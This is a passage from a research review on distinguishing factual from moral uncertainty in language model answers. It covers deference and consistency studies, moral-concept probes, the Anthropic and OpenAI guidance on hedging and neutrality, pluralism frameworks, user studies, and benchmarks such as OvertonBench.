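Given these results, the drinks tax test needs a control version with an irrelevant passage of the same length, perhaps about the city's bus timetable. Only changes larger than those in the control would count as effects of the supplied facts. The format must also stay the same throughout. Asking for a forecast and a value before the verdict would make the reasons easier to compare, but the order can change the verdict. In the fragility study, putting the explanation first raised the share of verdicts that blamed everyone or no one from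 15.2% to 20.5%. Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

### Adding consequences and ranking values

*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) is the closest precedent for the proposed test. The researchers gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas, each of which set one value against another. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife and must choose between truth and loyalty. After a model had chosen, the researchers added bad consequences to its choice and good consequences to the alternative. GPT-4o changed its choice in 5.6% of dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT-3.5 did so in 9–10%, and Qwen2 7B in 31.9%.

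Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models lean towards deontology, the view that duties matter independently of results. But a model may already have taken the likely consequences into account, or the added consequences may have been too minor to outweigh the value at stake. Swapping the order of the two actions was enough to change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice in 3.9% of dilemmas. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero, so they measured whether a verdict changed, but not whether a split between repeated answers disappeared.

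Changing a verdict after learning new facts can be reasonable. Someone who judges actions by their results should reconsider when the results turn out to be bad. The fragility study makes a similar point about some of its persuasion cues. When a narrator adds "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", the story contains new evidence about who is to blame, so a changed verdict may be sensible.

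The proposed test therefore measures the split in answers that remains once the facts are fixed. A councillor with stable values could support a drinks tax that works and oppose one that fails. Her change of verdict would show that the facts matter to her, but not that the question is purely factual or that her values are uncertain. Models A and B both respond to the facts in this way, and they can be told apart only by their answers to the version in which the tax works.

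Stipulating values in the prompt has had mixed results. Yuan and colleagues also told models which of two values was more important, and found that an explicit statement guided choices better than examples did. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used a much more detailed prompt, which gave each of 60 values an importance score from 0 to 1 and told the model to judge by that profile alone. These profiles moved the models' verdicts much closer to the human shares, as described earlier. Moore and colleagues only added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to questions from a psychological questionnaire, and unrelated values often influenced the answers more than the relevant one did.

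If the model's answers remain split after the prompt stipulates a value, the instruction may have been too vague. A full sentence, such as "Assume that adults' free choice matters more than a moderate gain in health", should work better than a single word. The researcher could first check that the model applies the ranking correctly in easy cases.

### Models that defer to the prompt

A model may also change its answer because it tends to agree with whichever option the prompt favours. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured this tendency in nine models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-4o families. They asked 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. A note before the question claimed that experts, or most respondents, had chosen one option, but gave no reason. "Helpful" notes named the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, and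 "misleading" notes named the other.

On factual questions, helpful notes corrected 40.2% of wrong answers, while misleading notes overturned 31.8% of right ones. On moral questions the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%, so the models followed both kinds of note about equally often. GPT-4o resisted the notes better than most models but showed a similar pattern. It followed 20.9% of helpful notes and 6.4% of misleading ones on factual questions, compared with 15.3% and 13.1% on moral questions.

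Deference could easily produce a false result in the drinks-tax test. A prompt saying that the tax works also suggests that the tax is a good idea, and a deferential model might respond only to that suggestion. Adding a prompt with the opposite facts does not solve this, because such a model would defer to that prompt too. The researcher also needs a prompt that says only that experts favour the tax. If that prompt raised Model A's replies in favour from 50 to 90, the 95 in favour after the factual statement would be poor evidence that a missing fact had caused the split.

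Asking a model for reasons does not prevent deference. When Kim and Flanigan had the models reason briefly before answering the moral questions, the rates of deference rose to 51.0% for helpful notes and 50.7% for misleading ones. They also examined 500 replies in which a model had reasoned and then followed a misleading note. In 35% of the replies to factual questions, the model reasoned to the right answer and then gave the wrong one. This happened in only 16% of the replies to moral questions, and in most of the others the model used the claim about experts or the majority in its argument. A researcher who reads such reasons to learn why answers split may therefore find only what the prompt suggested.

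An instruction not to follow a consensus without evidence reduced both rates on moral questions to about 17%. The drinks-tax test could include a similar instruction, as long as the instruction didn't also make the model ignore the facts it was supposed to assume.

### What a benchmark answer means for a moral question

The terms "helpful" and "misleading" assume that each question has a correct answer. That assumption is straightforward for factual questions. For example, one was about turning up a music player, which raises the amplitude of the sound and not its frequency. The moral questions came from a collection called ETHICS, which attaches a verdict to each item. Kim and Flanigan use these verdicts as a reference for measurement and explicitly do not regard them as objective moral truth.

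Before seeing any note, the nine models matched the moral verdicts only 50.3% of the time, which is chance for two options. This makes it hard to interpret the main finding, that notes against a model's answer changed it equally often whether the answer was right or wrong. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, that result is expected, because the model has no basis for treating the items it gets right differently from those it gets wrong. The result shows that models are easily swayed on these questions, but it is weak evidence that they cannot tell good moral advice from bad.

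Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on items where at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer. Their counts imply that the models also matched the benchmark on only about 51% of these, so the items do not seem to have been merely difficult or controversial. Models that agree with one another but not with the benchmark may share a different moral view, or may all have misread the two options. The second explanation is worth checking because Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, could predict ETHICS verdicts from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B with 84–95% accuracy. However, they trained their probes on the benchmark's verdicts, which gave the probes an advantage, so the comparison is only suggestive.

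People dispute questions like assisted death, so a benchmark with a single correct verdict would impose an answer. Moving the model toward either verdict would not count as helpful, and a good model should not change its answer just because a note mentions experts or a majority. A fairer measure for contested questions would compare the effect of such a note with the effect of a relevant fact or argument. A model that responds to arguments and ignores bare endorsements is selective about what changes its answer, whichever verdict it reaches.

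### What probes have found

Looking inside a model avoids some of the problems with prompts but has its own. If a probe can predict a property from a model's activations, the activations contain information related to that property, but the model may not use that information when it answers. The probe may also have learned something that accompanies the property in its training examples, such as writing style.

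Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes on three small base models to recognise six moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe defines a direction in activation space, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. In the main model, the average similarity was about 0.26 for the moral concerns but only 0.013 for six other properties, including tense and topic. The models therefore represent the moral concerns as distinct but related, although the experiment did not rule out that what they share is emotional force rather than morality.

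The same study trained probes on 300 dilemmas. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. On average, the directions for the two concerns in a dilemma accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with about 4% for unrelated pairs of concerns. Reblitz-Richardson calls most of the rest "conflict-specific structure" and concludes that the models represent moral tension itself.

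That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The dilemmas were told as stories, but the single-concern examples were plain statements, and the paper acknowledges that this difference in style probably explains part of the remaining 88%. The probes also learned to distinguish dilemmas only from neutral sentences, not from moral stories without a conflict or from stories about factual doubt. A direction that separates a nurse's dilemma from a neutral sentence could therefore equally represent conflict or drama.

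Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) changed activations while studying whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar and high prices. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the perfectly grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. It also rated objects as more valuable when they appeared beside good deeds, with a correlation of 0.73 between its price ratings and the morality of the deed. The researchers had paired both cheap and expensive objects with both good and bad deeds, so the pairing did not explain this correlation. Closed models mostly kept grammar separate from morality, but GPT-5.4 nano had a correlation of 0.46 between price and morality.

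Cho and colleagues then located the direction for moral goodness in Qwen 2.5 7B's activations and reversed it while the model rated prices. The correlation between its ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, while its ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change. Moral information had therefore been distorting the price ratings, which the researchers could not have established with a probe alone. Removing the direction instead of reversing it did not work reliably, and they do not know why.

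A price is a fact, so here moral content changed a factual estimate. Something similar might happen with the drinks tax. If a model forecasts worse effects whenever it starts to argue against the tax, its forecasts and values will vary together even if it has good data. Holding the forecast constant in the prompt would remove that link, which is another reason to prefer intervening over reading the reasons in sampled replies.

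Xu and colleagues came closest to connecting a conflict inside a model with variation in its answers. They trained one probe on deontological verdicts and another on utilitarian ones, which depend on consequences. From the probability of approval that each probe predicts, p_d and p_u, they computed a conflict score:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Here c is a probe's confidence, 2|p − 0.5|. If the deontological probe gives 0.9 and the utilitarian one 0.2, the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If they give 0.6 and 0.4, the score is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because both probes have low confidence.

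The researchers sampled ten answers to each of a set of scenarios with high or low scores. Answers varied more when the score was high, with correlations of 0.36 for Mistral 7B, 0.29 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. Conflict between the probes accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in entropy. Difficulty may explain even this, because hard scenarios could both make the probes conflict and make the answers vary, and the analysis did not control for it.

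Xu and colleagues also later found that rewording a scenario without changing its meaning often changed the probes' predictions, so the probes relied partly on the benchmark's phrasing. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed how often the models chose option A or B but did not make their answers more accurate. This is reason to doubt that the probes had found what drives the models' moral judgements.

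None of these studies compared moral conflict with factual doubt, and there seems to be no published probe that separates the two. The studies of factual uncertainty probes discussed earlier did not include moral questions. High conflict scores might therefore be just as common when a model is uncertain about a policy's effects as when duties and consequences conflict.

The supply-the-fact test could provide training examples for such a probe. Researchers could collect questions on which a model's answers stop splitting once the prompt includes the facts, and questions on which they keep splitting until the prompt includes a ranking of the values. Both groups should cover the same topics in the same style, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising words like "tax" or "dying". The probe would then have to work on reworded questions and new topics. Finally, changing the activations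 along the direction for factual doubt should change the model's confidence in its forecasts but not its ranking of health and free choice. Any mistakes in the original test, such as counting deference as a response to facts, would carry over into the probe's training examples.

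## How to tell users which kind of doubt they face: developers' rules and user studies

A developer who knew exactly why a model's answers split would still have to decide what the model should tell users, who normally see only one reply. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published relevant rules, which call for models to admit when they are unsure of a fact and to describe the main positions when people disagree about a moral question. The companies differ on whether a model should express doubt about a moral question the way it would about a fact, such as someone's birthday.

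### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants its model Claude to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith explain that the company generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules. They want Claude to act well under "moral uncertainty and disagreement", and they don't want it to hedge everything when it helps people.

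Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated about factual claims, which means conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has good reason for. If a calibrated model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. Anthropic also asks Claude to treat moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open empirical ones, and to spread its confidence over several moral views instead of adopting one framework. This is close to the approach of MacAskill and colleagues. But calibration is much harder to check in ethics, because there is no agreed list of right answers to compare a model's confidence with.

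In a passage on even-handedness, the constitution also compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people with opposing convictions and so keep some of their opinions to themselves. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms, and be able to argue for a position in words its supporters would accept. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly, even if some users won't like it.

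This rule usefully separates questions with clear evidence from all others, but it groups ambiguous evidence with differing values. A reply on the drinks tax could follow the rule by presenting supporters and opponents fairly, and the user might still not learn that the two sides disagree partly about what shoppers will do and partly about liberty.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values. One is honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*,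 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

In its October 2025 rules, OpenAI (2025) distinguished three kinds of question, though a revision has since changed some defaults. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should simply chat. On moral questions, it should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI's example was "Should euthanasia be legal?", which is nearly the assisted-death question. The rules made an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, so a model asked whether slavery should be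 legal should clearly answer that it is wrong.

Where there are several perspectives, the model should give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards can conflict. For example, many people may accept a claim about a drinks tax that the sales figures contradict. In a disagreement about values, evidence may favour neither side. Attention would then depend only on acceptance, and a minority's moral view would get less space just because few people hold it.

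A separate section said that models should express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does, and more explicitly when the doubt is greater or a mistake would be more serious. OpenAI listed five sources of uncertainty: limits of knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear instructions, questions that nobody can settle, and predictions. The list did not include moral uncertainty. Instead, a model that gives an opinion should present it as "inherently subjective rather than expressing uncertainty".

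The section also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. When to hedge also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. If the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has a probability q of being right, it can expect 4q points from a confident answer, 1 + 2q from a hedged one and 2 from no answer. A confident answer is best when q is above 0.5 and no answer is best when q is below 0.5, so hedging is never better than both. If a confident wrong answer is worth −4 points, however, hedging is best when q is between 0.5 and about 0.83. The ranking and these calculations apply only to questions with an agreed right answer.

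The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence | State the conclusion plainly, even if it is unwelcome. | Emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. |
| Disputed evidence | Give balanced information and convey the right degree of confidence. | Describe the significant views, and express uncertainty if it should affect what the user does. |
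| Disputed values | Give balanced information and generally do not volunteer an opinion. | Describe laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance. |
| Doubt about a moral view | Treat it much like doubt about an open factual question. | Present any opinion as subjective, not as uncertain. |

The last row involves a dispute in moral philosophy. A realist would object to calling every moral opinion subjective, whereas a relativist would object to "I'm not sure" because it suggests there is one answer to find. A developer can avoid taking sides by having the model name the conflicting values, which is accurate on either view.

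### Three ways to represent many values

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could respect people's different values. In Overton pluralism, one reply covers the reasonable views. In distributional pluralism, many replies together match a population's views. In steerable pluralism, the model can answer from a particular perspective on request, such as that of a utilitarian or a Catholic.

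Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it serves a single user badly. Suppose 70% of a country's people support assisted death and a model's answers match that split. If two sisters ask separately because their father is dying, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) that the model will give them opposite answers. Each reply may read like considered advice, and neither sister can tell that it was chosen at random. The model could avoid this by telling both sisters that about 70% of people support assisted death.

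In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and an acceptable reply is that it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "yes". The random verdict gives no moral guidance, but the user at least knows how the model chose it.

Steerable pluralism works well when users choose the perspective. Under the 2025 rules, a model should normally agree to argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, and a user who asks for this argument knows it is one-sided. A developer who builds a product on the model can also choose the perspective. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model tells a user that affirmative action is inherently contradictory. OpenAI acknowledged that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally allowed such instructions, but not where users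 expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT.

Overton pluralism comes closest to what someone asking a contested question needs, but a reply can list all the reasonable views without explaining why people hold them. For example, "Some favour a drinks tax and others oppose it" covers both views but gives no reasons for either.

### Neutrality as equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, proposes a way for developers to check whether such a reply is fair in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Under his standard, "maximum equal approval", as many people as possible on each side of a controversy should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. To measure this, researchers survey people on each side about several possible answers. Respondents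 can approve of an answer that represents their view fairly even if they disagree with its conclusion.

Stray considers but rejects the alternative of training a model to have no effect on people's opinions. Such a model would resist every change of opinion, including those based on good evidence, and might hide facts or lie to prevent them. If new sales figures showed that drinks taxes fail, the model might not mention them to a supporter of the taxes.

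One difficulty with equal approval is that "maximum" and "equal" can conflict. Suppose 90% of the drinks tax's supporters and 62% of its opponents approve of one answer, while 60% of each group approve of another. Strict equality favours the second answer, although more people in each group approve of the first. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. The first answer wins on one reading of that phrase, because at least 62% of each side approve of it. Survey error also makes exact equality impossible to establish. With 100 respondents on each side and approval near 60%, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

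A more serious problem arises when one side is wrong about the facts. Most people who believe the Earth is round would approve of an accurate answer about its shape, but many who believe it is flat might not, so making approval equal could require a worse answer. The same could happen within a mixed question, if opponents of the drinks tax approved only of answers that exaggerated how many residents would shop in the next town. Stray accepts that the process will not always give an ideal result and recommends it as a default when more specific knowledge is lacking. The process should therefore work best for the part of an answer that deals with values, after the model has stated what the evidence supports.

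The method also depends on how people are grouped into sides. Some opponents of assisted death are religious believers who think it is always wrong to help end a life, and others are disability campaigners who fear that vulnerable people will be pressured into it. An answer that describes only the religious objection could win the approval of half the opponents while leaving out the campaigners' objection.

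### Two opposite errors

A model that mistakes a factual question for a question of values is likely to produce false balance, presenting a settled fact as if it were open, as in "Some people think the Earth is flat, while others think it is round." Anthropic tells Claude in its constitution that even-handedness does not justify false balance, and OpenAI warned against "false neutrality". In one of OpenAI's examples, a model that is asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports wrongly replies that the question is complex. A model may also accept a mistaken assumption in the user's question. OpenAI clarified its rules on false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

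The opposite mistake leads to an unmarked value judgement, a verdict that rests on a disputed value but that the model presents as fact. An example is "The evidence shows that cities should tax sugary drinks." Evidence can show that sales fall and perhaps that health improves, but whether cities should tax the drinks also depends on how much those gains matter compared with free choice. The sentence leaves out that judgement, so a reader who cares more about liberty may think she is disagreeing with the science.

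A single word can also hide a value judgement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) classifies the risks that arise when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally decide what it should mean. Suppose a user asks whether the drinks tax is fair. "Fair" could mean that everyone pays the same amount per bottle, that everyone gives up a similar share of their income, or that people pay for the health costs they cause. A model that replies "No, because poor households pay a larger share of their income" has chosen the second meaning. Its claim about household budgets may be accurate, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong.

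A general instruction to be more balanced or more decisive tends to reduce one error and increase the other. A model that presents both sides more often will probably do so on some settled questions, and one that gives firm answers more often will give some that rest on disputed values. Questions that involve both facts and values carry both risks, so whether the reply should be firm or balanced depends on the sentence.

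An example in the 2025 Spec shows how hard this is. The approved reply to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" mentions revenue for public services, fairness, weaker investment and the risk of rich people moving their money abroad. It ends with the point that the decision involves values as well as economic effects. The reply is balanced, but it mixes testable economic predictions with an untestable principle, fairness. It also doesn't indicate how strong the evidence for any of the predictions is.

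### Answers to the three example questions

For Adam Kalai's birthday, the user needs to know how likely the model is to be right and where to check. If a model's sampled answers give a different date each time, a good reply would be:

> I don't know Adam Kalai's birthday. Any date I named would be a guess and almost certainly wrong. His website or a published biography may give it.

If nearly all the samples agreed, and such agreement had proved reliable on similar questions, the model could give the date along with its confidence. Under the 2025 Spec, it would express that confidence in words such as "I think", because OpenAI told models to avoid percentages unless asked. Words are easier to read, but two readers may take "I think" to mean different probabilities. A number is more useful when a decision depends on the answer.

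On assisted death, the reply should explain what each position rests on:

> People who agree on the medical facts still disagree about this because they weigh values differently. Supporters mostly argue that competent adults who are dying should be free to decide how much suffering to bear. Some opponents fear that frail people would feel pressure to choose death to avoid being a burden. Others believe helping to end a life is always wrong. Better evidence about safeguards could change the minds of people who worry mainly about pressure, but it would matter much less to those who object in principle.

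This reply separates two groups of opponents, only one of which is likely to respond to evidence. It also contains no phrase like "I'm not sure", which could suggest that the model had failed to look something up. A model that is unsure which side is right could still say that it finds the question hard, as long as it explains why.

The drinks tax needs both treatments, one after the other:

> Some of the doubt is about what the tax would do. A tax that raises prices usually reduces sales of sugary drinks in the city. Some residents will shop elsewhere, and how many depends partly on how close the nearest untaxed shops are. The effect on health is less certain, because it takes years to appear and depends on what people drink instead. Poorer households usually pay a larger share of their income in tax on these drinks. The rest of the doubt is about values. Even if you knew all the effects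 exactly, you would still have to decide how large a gain in health justifies steering adults' choices, and whether it is acceptable for the poor to carry more of the cost. If you tell me which city you mean, I can look for local sales figures.

A user can see from this reply that sales figures might settle one part of her doubt but would not affect the other. The offer at the end concerns only the factual part. The model could also offer to work out what follows from the user's own priorities, a form of steerable pluralism in which she chooses the perspective.

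These replies are longer than a simple verdict, and many users want something short. The drinks-tax reply could still separate the forecast from the value judgment in one sentence: "It would probably cut sales, though the health benefits are less certain, and whether that justifies the tax depends on how much you mind the city steering people's choices."

### Should the model give its own view?

Anthropic and OpenAI both lean towards reticence on contested moral questions. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, and if a user asks for one, it may decline while acknowledging that it has a view. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI explained that an assistant ought to "assist humanity, not to shape it". An acceptable reply to a question about affirmative action was that the model had no opinions on it but could present several perspectives.

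The best argument for stating a view is honesty. If a model favours assisted death in 97 of 100 replies when asked for a verdict, it has a leaning in some sense, and "I don't have any opinions" is misleading. The leaning may also affect which arguments the model puts first and how well it makes them, and users can allow for this if they know about it. People also sometimes want advice, and a model that answered every hard question with a survey of opinion would not be much help.

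The case against models giving their own opinions rests largely on scale. One model may give the same opinion to millions of people, and models from different companies often lean the same way. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models. The researchers asked the models to include their "own subjective thoughts" but did not ask them to persuade anyone. Afterwards, people of all political orientations were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, with shifts of up to two percentage points. Stray does not regard the shift in itself as evidence of bias, since people may have heard good arguments, but neither the voters nor the developers could easily tell whether they had.

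A model's moral views may also be a by-product of what its developer rewarded in training, whereas a person can usually explain how experience and reflection led to her position. Scherrer and colleagues suspected this when they found that several companies' models shared firm preferences on ambiguous dilemmas. A model that answers yes in 55 out of 100 replies has no stable view, so stating one would present a random draw as a conviction.

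On balance, the risk of influencing so many people is a good reason for models not to volunteer verdicts on contested values. But when a user asks directly, a model with a stable leaning should not deny having one. It could set out the positions, then state its leaning, name the value behind it, and describe what someone with different priorities would conclude. A model without a stable leaning should explain that it does not reliably favor either side. The developer would have to establish which case applies by sampling the model repeatedly beforehand, because the model has no access to its other replies.

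A model that withholds its moral view should still answer factual questions. For example, it can say that it expects sales to fall without giving a view on whether the tax is right.

### How users respond

Research on hedging has mostly used factual questions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Their accuracy seems to have improved because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

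The difference in wording could matter for moral questions, because a developer might use the first person for a model's ignorance and an impersonal phrase for a disagreement among people. If the result carries over, users may pay less attention to the impersonal phrase, so it would be safer to say that people disagree than to say that the matter is unclear.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's estimates of whether the answers were right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers to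 trust. The effect of length matters for questions that are both factual and moral, such as whether to tax drinks, because a careful reply is long and its length may make its forecasts seem more certain than they are.

Studies of moral and political questions have mostly tested answers that give a verdict instead of answers that hedge. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes against it. They showed 767 Americans one of these answers each, then asked them to judge such a dilemma. People's judgements shifted towards the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet about four in five said they would have judged the same way without it. The two sisters in the earlier example might therefore disagree because the chatbot happened to give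 them different answers, while each believes that she made up her own mind.

In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had 299 people talk with a model that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no deliberate slant. People who talked with a slanted model were more likely to adopt opinions that matched its slant, even if that slant opposed their own party. The models did not announce their slant, so the experiment shows that unmarked value judgements can influence people's opinions but does not measure how much a label would help.

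Balanced wording seems to change how people see a model. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents saw most models as leaning left, but found the answers less slanted when the researchers prompted models to be neutral. The study is similar to the survey that Stray proposes. However, an answer that seems less slanted is not necessarily more accurate, and it may not help readers tell facts from values.

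None of these experiments compares factual hedging with moral hedging. A study could do so with one question that involves both facts and values, and three replies of equal length. For the drinks tax, the first reply would only call the issue complex, the second would express doubt about the effects and the values without separating them, and the third would express the two doubts separately. Participants would say what information, if any, could change their minds, and then see sales figures from a city where the tax had worked. If the third reply helps, people who had doubts about sales should revise their forecasts, and people who object to the tax on grounds of liberty should be able to accept the figures without feeling that they must also accept the tax.

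## Measuring whether a whole answer keeps facts and values apart

Suppose two replies recommend a tax on sugary drinks. One presents the tax as what the evidence requires. The other explains that the recommendation puts health ahead of free choice, and that people who accept the same evidence disagree about this. A test that records only the recommendation gives both replies the same score, although only the second shows the user that the disagreement is about values.

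Counting verdicts can also miss variety within replies. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used a language model to label each whole reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Models trained or prompted to be helpful gave less varied samples than base models, but the paper attributes much of this to longer replies that each combine information from several base-model samples. Such a model may give similar replies because each one already contains several views.

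### Fifty clinical dilemmas

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, measured both the verdicts and the text of models' answers. They wrote 50 cases in which a doctor must choose between two medically reasonable options. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians think the procedures are out of proportion to the likely benefit.

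Each case sets at least two of four values against each other: autonomy, beneficence (acting for the patient's good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed, often because the choice depended mainly on clinical evidence. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then answered each case ten times at temperature 1, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

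The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes, and the median entropy was 0.855 bits, equivalent to an 18 to 7 split. Eleven of the twelve models had a median entropy of zero. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in ten on 82% of the cases. The models also did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians (the average correlation was −0.005). As in the kidney study, the human and model figures measure different things and need not match. But anyone who took a model's low entropy as a sign of an easy question would have been wrong about many of these cases.

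The written replies were much less one-sided than the verdicts. A classifier marked which of the four values each sentence discussed, ignoring sentences that only restated the case. The coverage of a reply is then

½ × (share of the values favouring option 1 that it mentions + share of the values favouring option 2 that it mentions)

In a psychiatric emergency, for example, beneficence and nonmaleficence favour holding the patient involuntarily, while autonomy and justice favour the alternative. A reply that mentions every principle except justice covers all of the first pair and half of the second, so it scores ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. The mean score across models was 0.86.

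A second score, which measured how much of the reply each value took up, averaged 0.61. Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may spend more words on the values behind their chosen option. However, the score averages over both options, so it shows that attention was uneven but not which option's values received more of it.

High coverage is also weaker evidence of openness than it looks. "I respect your wishes, but you need to stay in hospital for your own safety" mentions values on both sides but leaves out that another doctor might reasonably decide otherwise. The classifier also made mistakes. Two reviewers each accepted its labels for about 86% of sentences. Chandak and colleagues warn that unsupported labels, such as those it gave to routine follow-up plans, could have inflated coverage.

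The models' consistency was more robust. Rewording the value-laden sentences changed fewer than 9% of recommendations, compared with 3% when the researchers reran the original cases. Reversing those sentences, for instance by having the patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23%. When the researchers stopped telling models that they had to choose, about 99% of replies still recommended one option. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly consistent on 46 cases, compared with 40 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The two models' majority recommendations differed on six cases, so a software update could change a patient's advice.

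### Asking people whether an answer represents them

The clinical study fixed the list of values in advance. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, instead let the public supply the views. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions on politics and everyday values. Each of 1,208 Americans took three of them, and for each question did three things:

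1. They wrote a short answer of their own.
2. They rated replies from eight models for how well each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted to agree, disagree or stay neutral on at least ten answers by other participants.

A program grouped people who had voted alike, choosing the number of groups separately for each question. The groups seem to reflect real differences, because people agreed with 85% of the statements they judged from their own group and 49% of those from outside it. A reply represents a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4. For a question x with a set of views W(x), the score of a model M is

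Coverage(M, x) = (number of views in W(x) that the reply represents) ÷ (number of views in W(x))

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over all questions. A weighted version weights each view by the share of participants who hold it. On gun control, the program found six views. The reply from OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them, so its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33. About 61% of participants held one of those views and about 5% held the other, so its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models represented none of the six.

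Adjusted for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. The score would be only 0.69 even if a view counted as represented whenever any of the eight replies represented it. The rankings depended heavily on the questions. On the 15 political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 came last, but DeepSeek V3 came first on the other 45.

Some of the shortfall may come from the grouping. About 60 people answered each question. On a question about firing government workers, the program divided them into 19 groups. DeepSeek V3 represented four of these groups, which held 64% of the participants. The 15 groups it missed had about 21 members in total, so a score that treats each of them as a distinct public view depends on the ratings of only one or two people per group.

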